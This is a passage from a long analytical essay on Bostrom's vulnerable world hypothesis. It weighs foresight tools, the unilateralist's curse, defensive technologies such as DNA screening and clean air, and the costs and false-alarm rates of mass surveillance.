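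Another tool would explore the possible consequences of a proposed action. After a user described the action and the situation, the software would identify the main actors, simulate their decisions and use a "game master" model to judge the effects. It would repeat this hundreds of times and look for the points at which the outcomes diverge. Simple versions already exist. *Deep Future* describes an AI agent that takes about 15 minutes to do what its maker calls a multi-day strategic analysis.

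The speed of these simulations is easier to show than their accuracy. Forethought notes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that a bias in the game master would affect every run. If the game master had Leahy's view of atomic bombs, none of five hundred runs would include them. A reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* who has experience of scenario planning says that much of its value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. Officials who receive four finished options from a computer may lose that skill and miss options that only they would have thought of.

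Finally, several governments could work from similar analyses. Forethought proposes automating the work of analysts who use public sources. The software would keep a database on organizations and people, compare each news story with it, and estimate what those involved probably want and may be hiding. If many people had similar analyses, it would be harder for anyone to exploit others' ignorance. Forethought also suggests that a trusted forecasting system with a good record could bring rival parties' expectations closer. If two governments both expect a pathogen to be easy to make in five years, they at least have a reason to talk about it. A government that distrusts the other's forecast may take the warning for a trick.

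### A map of dangers is itself dangerous

Forethought believes these tools will do the most good if many people have them. For a tool that finds dangerous technologies, wide access is also the main worry, because some users may want to build those technologies.

In reality, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard could not justify secrecy without spreading the secret. Before the Manhattan Project began, he asked other physicists not to publish their work on nuclear fission. He had some success, but a few refused because they wanted to see their work in print or thought openness sacred to science. In arguing for the use of science fiction in forecasting, Ćirković mentions that Szilard had drawn inspiration from H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel that predicted nuclear war. The novel was a remarkable success for foresight, appearing 19 years before Szilard thought of the chain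 reaction, but it also suggests that a warning can help bring about the invention it describes.

Nielsen compares the problem to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. He thinks something similar happened with AI, where early warnings of the danger seem to have inspired several people with an appetite for power to start what became the leading companies. He also worries about the effect on the people who search for dangerous technologies. Whether there is an easy way to make a nuclear weapon is a horrifying question but also a fascinating puzzle, and he admits he is tempted to solve it. A research programme that paid clever people to look for such methods would have to stop them from working the methods out in full.

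One possible reply is to make the map coarse, so that it might list a certain kind of experiment as needing a licence without explaining what a malicious person could do with the results. Mapmakers could also share the details only with a small group, or answer a laboratory's proposal for an experiment with just a yes or a no. These precautions would help against people who lack the skill to fill in the gaps. Experts are harder to keep out because they can infer from a refusal where to look, just as the expelled students in Bostrom's story start guessing after nuclear physics is banned. A tool that answers thousands of questions would reveal more than a single ban, because a patient user could vary a question slightly until the answer changed.

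Those who favour openness reply that secrecy also keeps out people who could build defences. The strength of this reply depends on the danger. If a weapon needs a rare material, naming the material lets governments control it, and the warning may help defenders more than attackers. But if the weapon needs only glass, metal and a battery, the materials are too common to control, and the warning gives attackers nearly all the instructions. Information about dangerous technologies is therefore safest to share when other protection is available, and most dangerous to share in the cases that lead Bostrom to call for surveillance.

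### Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand

A map can also fail because people can't see the danger until they have nearly everything they need to cause it. To show how this could happen under the real laws of physics, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. A thin layer of magnesium oxide coats each grain and keeps it from reacting. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to imagine one.

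Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. Magnesium burns so hot that the fire breaks through the coating on the neighbouring grains and splits the carbon dioxide in the air, which releases more oxygen. The fire therefore sustains itself and spreads wherever there is sand. The disaster seems absurd to the inhabitants until they understand this chemistry, and by then anybody can start the fire, because only their ignorance had protected them.

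The planet is a problem for Ćirković's plan because the mapmakers would have to learn the chemistry to mark it as dangerous, and by then they would have the recipe. Nielsen calls simple, hugely destructive and nearly ungovernable methods like this "recipes for ruin". He does not claim that Earth has one, but asks whether there could be some that humans don't yet know enough to recognize.

Ćirković's best answer is that real technologies take many steps. Even on Nielsen's planet, the chemists would probably burn a few grains in a sealed vessel before anybody lit the desert, and a cautious chemist might then see the danger and stop. If the discovery stayed in that one laboratory, there would be a short interval in which foresight could help. The interval would be longer if the next steps required scarce equipment or years of skilled work, as they did with the atomic bomb. Biologists have tried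 to use such an interval by warning against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, before anybody can make them. Mapping can therefore work when a danger becomes visible several difficult steps before it becomes usable, but it fails when both happen at once. Nobody can tell from the urn alone how common such failures are.

Nielsen adds that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the state of the world as well as on physics. A molecule that would cause a pandemic in one population may be harmless in another whose immune systems can deal with it. Mapmakers would have to revise their map as immunity, infrastructure and defences changed, and a branch once marked safe could become dangerous without any new invention.

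### Why many independent actors defeat restraint

Even if the map is accurate, stays in the right hands and arrives in time, people still have to leave the dangerous technology alone, and in Bostrom's amended urn metaphor, many people are drawing from the urn. If 100 laboratories could each develop the technology, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that none does, each laboratory's chance of going ahead would have to be about one in 10,000.

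Laboratories can do harm even when they are neither reckless nor selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) assumes that every actor wants only the common good. Each one estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the initiative is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will wrongly think it beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 58 per cent. The risk rises even though the group's average judgement is no worse, because the most optimistic member can act alone.

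Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Actors can reduce the curse by sharing their evidence and reasoning, and tools for AI-assisted deliberation might help them do it. With a dangerous discovery, though, sharing the evidence may be the act in dispute. They can also correct for the curse without talking, if each considers what it would mean if everybody else had looked at the same question and decided against acting, and then requires a more favourable estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, four actors should each require an estimated value above 1 instead of above zero. If the true value is −1, this cuts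 the chance that at least one of them mistakenly goes ahead from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. A third option is to vote and accept the result. With five actors and the same errors, the chance that a majority wrongly favours the initiative is only about 3 per cent, compared with a 58 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead when each acts alone.

Scientists have paused potentially dangerous research at least once. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists settled on guidelines for continuing. This is encouraging, but the scientists knew who the other researchers were, the pause lasted less than a year, and they expected to go back to work. Leaving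 an easily weaponized technology undiscovered would mean asking people in every country to give up a line of research indefinitely. National laws do not solve this because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the country with the most favourable view of the research is the most likely to allow it.

There is also a case for letting people act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and that it is not clear whether their principle would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as evidence against the principle. In the principle's defense, Bostrom and colleagues say that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence.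 Neither point settles how often the mavericks were right. But no past invention has destroyed civilization, and a policy of letting people act alone could do very badly if a mistake were not survivable, even if it did well when every mistake was.

None of these remedies would restrain the apocalyptic residual, who do not want the common good and would ignore the vote. An early warning helps against them mainly because fewer people can use a technology while it is still difficult. If ten laboratories were capable instead of 100, each with the same 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 per cent. A government can also watch ten laboratories much more easily than a whole population, so a map that came early enough could make prevention less intrusive, even where prevention was still needed.

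Forethought observes that one group can often speed up a useful tool by itself, whereas delaying a harmful one may require a consensus. If 100 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of inventing a defence, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The other groups need to agree only if they are asked to help pay for it.

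## The case for building defences first

Defences such as clean air, vaccines and secure software address Bostrom's problem by reducing the damage each attack does, whereas policing reduces the number of attacks.

Bostrom's guess of one person in a million implies 8,000 potential attackers. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the police would have to stop practically all of them. With defences that limited each release to 100,000 deaths, 800 million people would die if all 8,000 attackers succeeded, which is still below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. That would not be safe, but the police would no longer have to stop nearly every attacker, and stopping nine in ten would cut the toll to 80 million.

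People who want to build defences first claim that collective reasoning could replace most intrusive surveillance. A society that reasons well would protect the likely targets, control the few purchases a weapon-maker has to make, and leave everybody else alone.

### Deutsch's argument from the growth of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gives the most general version of the argument. He says in John Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics limit the knowledge people can create. He told Patel that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out humanity at almost any time in the past, but would now just mean "higher taxation". This overstates what we can do now, because the only asteroid people have deliberately deflected was about 160 metres across.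 But astronomers who see an asteroid coming can now at least tell engineers what to build.

Deutsch rejects Bostrom's urn because he thinks every white ball people draw reduces the number of black balls left. A pathogen that would have destroyed a society without vaccines may be only a serious nuisance to one that can make them in a week. He adds that this is not a law of nature, and that the next ball could be black.

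A hypothetical example shows how much depends on his claim. Suppose that each major invention has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal. If that chance never changes, a civilization has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 inventions. If each harmless invention makes the next one 5 per cent less risky, the civilization has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving however many it makes. This is an argument for continuing to invent, but not for inventing faster, because doubling the pace would leave the 82 per cent unchanged. Speed helps only against dangers whose timing doesn't depend on the civilization's inventions, such as asteroids, or against an enemy who is also inventing.

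According to Patel, Deutsch thinks open, creative societies will invent protection faster than static, totalitarian ones can invent weapons. In Sam Harris's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch attributes this advantage to a "tradition of criticism", meaning institutions that let people find and correct errors. He thinks several societies tried to establish one, but only the European Enlightenment succeeded. On this view, a state that made its scientists afraid to disagree would give up its best protection.

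Deutsch also doubts that anyone can predict which knowledge will be needed. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he points out that nobody in 1900 who wanted abundant electricity by 2000 would have thought of studying the uranium atom. If he is right, a government that funded only research labelled "defensive" would miss some of the best defences, and a map of future technologies like Ćirković's would have large gaps.

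Someone using an easily weaponized technology can read what an open society publishes, so he doesn't have to out-invent anybody. Patel put a similar objection to Deutsch, citing the economist Tyler Cowen's view that destroying things costs far less than building them, and asked what happens when a new kind of bomb costs $60,000. Deutsch replied that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilization, and that even if they deliberately used every weapon they have, some would survive and resolve never to do it again. This may be a good answer to someone who predicts extinction, but Bostrom is concerned with any catastrophe at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

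Deutsch is less reassuring in his conversation with Walker. He says that nuclear weapons cost a smaller share of a country's wealth than they did in 1944, and that this share will keep falling. He credits the nuclear weapons of "Enlightenment countries" with giving us decades to deal with hostile states. That time will run out, and he thinks humanity is doomed unless it eventually finds a way to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors. Deterrence does nothing about the apocalyptic residual. Deutsch guesses that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, or about 80 people in today's population, compared with Bostrom's 8,000. Even 80 would require near-perfect policing if one successful attack were fatal. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the other guest, says nobody knows whether the defenders will outsmart the attackers.

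Deutsch cares about the order in which discoveries are made. When Patel asked about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, he said it might be reasonable to research laboratory security first, and called this a problem of scheduling. He accepted that a pause until laboratories met a certain standard could be reasonable in principle, though he suspected the pause would be unnecessary and the standard wrong.

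### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, centres his argument on when technologies are developed. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wants people to choose what they accelerate. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), spells out the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The approach adds a requirement to differential technological development, that nobody should gain protection by giving a central authority more power.

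Buterin thinks the two requirements belong together. People can live under loose, liberal institutions where defence is easy, because nobody can easily conquer them. If attack is easy instead, he expects a war of all against all that ends with the strongest in charge. Spreading technology without caring about defence therefore leaves a society exposed to catastrophe, or to somebody who takes over by offering protection and then keeps power permanently.

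He gives Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme example of defence through central control. He objects that the centre is often a source of risk itself. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and he adds that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, although the origin of the virus is still in dispute. He isn't satisfied with slowing technology down either. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he thinks that whoever cheats will eventually get ahead.

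These objections weaken the case for the policing Bostrom describes somewhat, but they don't show that a decentralized defence would be good enough. Buterin's argument that it would be relies on particular technologies, and his most detailed example is a pandemic.

### Air, masks and early detection

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has already helped to stop two potential pandemics. The day after scientists publish the new virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. A vaccine recipe that any modern medical facility can follow is due within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because filters and ventilation already clean the air indoors. Later, about 60 per cent put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak is over in two months. Simulations suggest that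 twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

An outbreak shrinks if each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other person on average. Suppose that each case would normally infect six people, and that filtering the air prevents 60 per cent of those infections, leaving 2.4. If 60 per cent of infected people then take precautions that work perfectly, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak slowly dies out. But if filtering prevented only half of the infections, the average would be 1.2, and the number of new cases per round would grow sixfold over ten rounds of infection. Real precautions don't work perfectly, so a society would want to plan for an average well below one.

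Unlike nearly every other measure that Bostrom considers, cleaner air protects people even if nobody knows who released the virus, or that anybody did. A filter removes particles whether they come from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an infected bat, and nobody has to identify the organism first. Respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) have the same advantage and can protect the people who keep food, water and electricity running. But they have to fit, and they have to be stockpiled nearby before an outbreak, because every country will want to buy them once it starts.

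Early detection gives the other defences time to work. Laboratories can look for known viruses in sewage, or sequence all the genetic material in it and search for anything that is increasing suspiciously fast. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days earlier is one thirty-second of the size. Detection doesn't help if officials wait for certainty before acting, or if a country hides an outbreak for fear that others will close their borders.

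### Screening orders for DNA

The measures above limit the damage after a release. DNA synthesis screening is meant to prevent the release by controlling the supply of DNA. Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening requires monitoring only some purchases by a small number of people, and cryptographic methods can hide even those orders from the screener.

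Much of the gene synthesis industry already screens orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to check both sequences and customers, and the consortium has put their share of world capacity at about 80 per cent. This gives less protection than such a high share implies, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, however small.

Tests have also found failures among suppliers that do screen. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, it had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent them. Turning fragments into a virus takes considerable skill, but the test suggests that many suppliers would not have noticed a customer who had that skill and meant harm.

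In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a team led by Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and found that screening software often failed to recognize the new versions. The team warned the software's makers, helped develop patches and published only afterwards. The patched software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. If each attacker had a 3 per cent chance of slipping through, the chance of stopping all of them would be 78 per cent with eight attackers and 9 per cent with 80. Screening can therefore be valuable, but it misses too much to be the only defence.

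The laws on DNA screening are weaker than the screening technology. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A rule attached to research grants also doesn't bind a company that sells only to private customers. In the European Union, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty, but it isn't binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

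Screening orders for synthetic DNA depends more on agreement than on new technology. Somebody has to keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date without helping people who want to misuse it, and governments have to make sure that suppliers who screen carefully don't lose business to those who don't.

### Software, and what decides who has the advantage

Defenders have the best chance of a head start in software. A company that has trained a model capable of finding security flaws can give it first to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and banking software. They search their own code, fix the flaws they find and send out updates before attackers can use the model.

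Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) helps to explain why building defences first could work. They argue that when both sides invest more, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later. For example, a program might have 100 flaws that attackers and defenders search for independently, with defenders repairing every one they find. If both sides find 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers have about nine they can use. If better tools let both find half, attackers have about 25. The number falls back to about nine when both find 90 per cent, and to about one at 99 per cent.

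Giving defenders a new model first lets them fix software flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently, and the model raises the share each side finds from 10 to 90 per cent. If attackers get the model while defenders are still at 10 per cent, they have 81 usable flaws until the defenders catch up. If defenders have already used it to find and fix flaws, attackers have nine. The length of the head start depends on how fast other developers can match the model, and it protects only people who install the updates.

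In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) are less optimistic about defence in general. They argue that exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. They also argue that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so AI does not inherently favour either side. Which side benefits depends on what a system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how its developer releases it, what safeguards it has and what sort of society it enters.

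Several of these factors are matters of choice. Corsi and colleagues contrast GPT-4, which OpenAI opened first to approved developers and then to more people, with BLOOM, a language model whose developers let anybody download it. A gradual release gives the developer time to notice trouble and respond, but it also requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank will probably qualify, while a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used code may not, even though attackers can reach them just as easily.

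Defence is harder in biology than in software. A software company can write a fix once and send it to a billion machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration for a similar reason. They write that some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to weaponize than to defend against. The best counterexample is clean air, because it can be in place before anyone knows what the pathogen is, but it does little against a disease that spreads through food or touch.

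### Who pays for it

Most of these defences are close to public goods, which protect people whether or not they have paid. Suppose that better filters for an office building cost $10,000 a year, save the owner $4,000 in sick leave and save everyone else in the city a total of $20,000 by slowing the spread of disease. The city as a whole gains from the filters, but the owner loses $6,000 a year by installing them. A society may therefore fail to build defences even when it knows exactly which ones it needs.

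Nielsen finds that Buterin, like Bostrom, leaves this problem unsolved. He considers taxing technologies that impose risks on others, including through an "AI danger tax" that would work somewhat like a carbon tax, but it is hard to price a harm that hasn't happened yet and may never happen. He also likes the idea of funding public goods through new financial instruments, which Buterin has helped to develop.

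Buterin offers two partial answers. First, many technologies that help people survive also improve their lives in normal times. Solar panels and batteries provide cheap power and keep working when an attack brings down the grid, so people will buy them without thinking about catastrophe. In the example above, if clean air also raised the staff's productivity by $6,000, the owner would break even. Second, Buterin suggests that if an AI takes over somebody's equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the owner or operator of the equipment should be legally liable. This would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security now. Liability would work less well for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for a billion deaths and the courts might not survive.

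### Where defences run out

Controls at supply points protect people only while attackers need to use those points. DNA screening would lose much of its value if cheap machines let people make long strands of DNA at home, unless the machines had screening built in. In the "easy nukes" scenario there is no supply point to control, and nobody knows how to make a city withstand a nuclear explosion.

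A supply point can also move after lawmakers have written the rules. Buterin gives the example of SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million. A government that relied on a few supply points would need staff to watch for such changes and a legislature willing to respond.

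Time is the hardest limit on building defences first. Buterin set his hypothetical pandemic in 2042, and a country that fitted clean-air systems in 5 per cent of its buildings each year would need ten years to reach half of them. He says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people in AI safety, who thought artificial general intelligence might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. If they were right, building good things faster would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow the development of dangerous ones.

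If liability rules proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. In one version, every industrial AI chip would need new signatures each week from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so the bodies could not use them to shut down a particular rival. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

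This is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but it would still create a central power over a technology that much of the economy uses, even though its proposer is one of the best-known opponents of central power. The brake would also have to be built into the chips before the emergency began, and governments would have to agree to this while the danger was still in dispute.

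## The case against mass surveillance

Buterin's emergency brake would give a few institutions control over AI chips. The High-tech Panopticon would let its operators see nearly everything anyone does, and its critics argue that this could make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom agrees that such a system could do great harm, but he discusses the harms only briefly, partly because he thinks people already know them well.

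The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that anyone who looks to the far future for new reasons to want more governance, as Bostrom did, should look just as hard for new reasons to want less. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", a lawyers' warning against changing the law to suit an extreme case. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more governance would prevent against one that it would cause.

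Hanson also doubts that the danger is growing. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more damage than before with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He cites Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on the unilateralist's curse, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. This evidence is about existing weapons, and a black ball would break the pattern. The lack of a rising trend therefore makes preparation seem less urgent but doesn't show that no black ball is coming.

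Hanson isn't against governance, but he wants people to improve it first so that they can have more of its benefits without the harms. He thinks collective reasoning would have to make strong powers safe before anyone granted them.

### What a world government might do with the power

Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing that free invention in open societies could replace the Panopticon, which he thinks would probably increase existential risk. He slightly overstates Bostrom's position, taking him to say that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires watching everyone on Earth. Bostrom calls for that only in extreme cases, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. But most of Tabarrok's objections apply to such a system whatever the reason for building it.

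In arguing for free invention, he assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote. In his simplest example, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralizes it. People who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black one first, while people who draw both together are safe. Faster invention also helps if the danger lasts only until the antidote arrives. Suppose a weapon is ten years away and its antidote is twenty. Doubling the pace of all research would halve both times, shortening the dangerous interval from ten years to five. If each dangerous year carried a 10 per cent chance of a fatal attack, the chance of surviving the interval would rise from 35 to 59 per cent.

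The weak point is the assumption that antidotes exist. Tabarrok thinks they almost certainly do, because there are at least 500 million harmless inventions for every black ball, but there may be none among them that helps against a particular pathogen. For "easy nukes", he suggests blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles powered by the bombs, which would let people live far apart. But rebuilding the world's cities would take decades, however fast the research went.

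His case against the surveillance state has more historical support. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's, and the governments of communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed more than 100 million people. The last figure is at the high end of historians' estimates, but no private group has killed nearly as many people as even the low estimates. The comparison is a little unfair, because so far only states have had the means to kill on this scale, and Bostrom is asking what happens when other people get them. Still, several of these governments killed mainly their own subjects, so a world government that ended war between states would not end this danger.

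Tabarrok explains how a world government could become dangerous even if its founders meant well. To prevent attacks for centuries, it would have to stay in power for centuries, and it would come to see its opponents as a threat to everyone's safety. He expects at least 15 per cent of humanity to resent and resist it, and points out that executing them would itself be a catastrophe. He gives no evidence for the 15 per cent, and even harsh governments don't kill most of the people who resent them. His argument that such a government would suppress invention is more convincing. New industries enrich people who then want political influence, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe, so rulers who wanted to stay secure would have reason to suppress harmless technologies along with dangerous ones.

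The people running a mass surveillance system would want better weapons than anybody else. Bostrom says a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break out, and his Panopticon needs AI that can watch everybody and call in armed police. Tabarrok concludes that the government responsible for preventing the discovery of civilization-destroying technologies, which Bostrom calls "black balls", would be searching for them itself.

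A government that never oppressed its people might still fail to protect them. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes some coordination problems trivial to solve, because the government can simply forbid the dangerous act. But as Tabarrok notes, most states could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels and choose not to, because the people who gain from a subsidy are better organized than the people who pay for it. This is also a problem for advocates of collective reasoning, since a government that ignores good advice about fuel may also ignore good advice about pathogens.

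Bostrom raises some of these objections in his own footnotes. He observes that a ruler who killed much of his population today would provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but that AI police and robot workers could remove both restraints. He adds that these technologies would probably weaken the motive too, since such a ruler would already be rich and secure. He also concedes that leaders with more power to watch people might be more prone to foolish decisions about risky technologies.

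Surveillance could damage collective reasoning directly. Bostrom expects that people who believe everything they say is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". If Deutsch is right that defences come from a tradition of criticism, then a biologist who keeps her doubts about official policy to herself makes everyone less safe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists mass surveillance and the loss of trust in institutions among the social risks of AI. She argues that such harms, each survivable on its own, could accumulate until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse.

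### Tyranny that nobody can end

The harm a tyranny does depends on how long it lasts. The economist Bryan Caplan considers the worst case in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's edited book on global catastrophic risks. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

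Caplan admits that this involves guesswork. He reasons from how earlier totalitarian regimes softened or fell. Dictators died and their successors often relaxed the system, and people could compare their lives with those of foreigners. Under a world government there would be no foreigners, and technologies that kept leaders alive longer or exposed disloyal officials could make succession less of a threat to the regime. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by such a government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

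If the risk stayed constant, 5 per cent over a thousand years would be about one chance in 20,000 per year. This figure does not estimate how much risk the Panopticon would add, though it sounds small beside the dangers Bostrom describes. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, a regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps. If dominating the world, crushing the opposition and surviving the founder's death each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But whoever captured an existing world government that watches everybody would have completed the first two steps, and the regime would have a one-in-ten chance of lasting.

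Caplan thinks that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse to create such a government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats. He concludes from the history of totalitarianism that moderation and inaction are underrated, since many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich anyway. That lesson suits problems that shrink when people leave them alone, but the threat from an easily made pathogen would not shrink. Caplan has never lost a night's sleep over his own estimate, and says that anyone the chapter frightens is taking him too seriously.

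Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry raise a related political objection in *Existential security*, a 2023 article in the journal that published Bostrom's paper. They ask whether attempts to safeguard humanity could end up globalizing power. Ćirković replies in a footnote that they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. This is a fair account of Bostrom's argument, in which a greater danger justifies greater powers, but cameras on 8 billion people would be just as useful to a tyrant if the threat that justified them turned out to be small. Somebody also has to judge the size of the threat, and officials may refuse to publish the evidence because it is an information hazard.

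### Eight million false alarms

Mass surveillance would harm innocent people even if the people running it were honest, because plotters are so rare. If one person in a million is a plotter, as Bostrom guesses, there are 8,000 among 8 billion people. A system that detected 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everybody else would catch 7,920 plotters, miss 80 and flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter caught.

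The ratio of innocent people flagged to plotters rises as plotters become rarer. If there were only 80 plotters, close to Deutsch's guess, the same system would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each one.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Per plotter caught, if 8,000 are plotting | Per plotter caught, if 80 are plotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 8 million | 1,010 | 101,000 |
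| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 per cent | 80,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

Bostrom thinks that in the "easy nukes" scenario, after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If everyone flagged were imprisoned, meeting that standard would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, and about 800,000 innocent people would still be in prison.

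He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. This is almost the same standard, because among people with a 1 per cent chance, there are 99 innocents for every plotter. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a flagged person has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. Even under this harsh policy, the police would need roughly ten times stronger grounds to imprison anyone.

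When the Panopticon flags someone, a human officer checks the screen before anything else happens. If officers cleared nine out of ten innocent people and never cleared a plotter, the ratio of innocent people to plotters among those not cleared would fall to about a hundred to one. But plotters can prepare innocent explanations. If officers also cleared one plotter in ten, the number still free would rise from 80 to 872. A government worried about a pathogen that could cause a catastrophe with a single release would therefore press its officers to clear fewer people, and more innocent people would suffer.

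These figures assume that the system judges each person once, but the tags would run all day. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, the average person would be flagged about once every three years. Staffing would be manageable, since at five minutes per case, some 83,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review a day's 8 million false alarms. Bostrom's alternative of showing each recording to a hundred random citizens would require 800 million viewings a day.

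The harm done by wrongly suspecting someone depends on what the authorities do next. In a milder version that Bostrom mentions, they would only keep people under weak suspicion away from the equipment and materials needed for an attack. Being unable to buy a DNA synthesizer might end a biologist's career, though it would hardly affect a baker.

### Whether repression creates people who want destruction

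Some people wronged by a security system might come to hate the society that built it. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the military later recruits her to work at a secret radio base. There she receives a message from another planet warning humans not to reply. By now she despises humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

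If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, surveillance could set off a vicious circle in which stricter policing creates more people who want destruction, and their existence justifies still stricter policing. But he offers no data, and his illustration, Ye Wenjie in *The Three-Body Problem*, is fictional. Even in the novel, her chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalized by ecological ideology rather than by totalitarianism.

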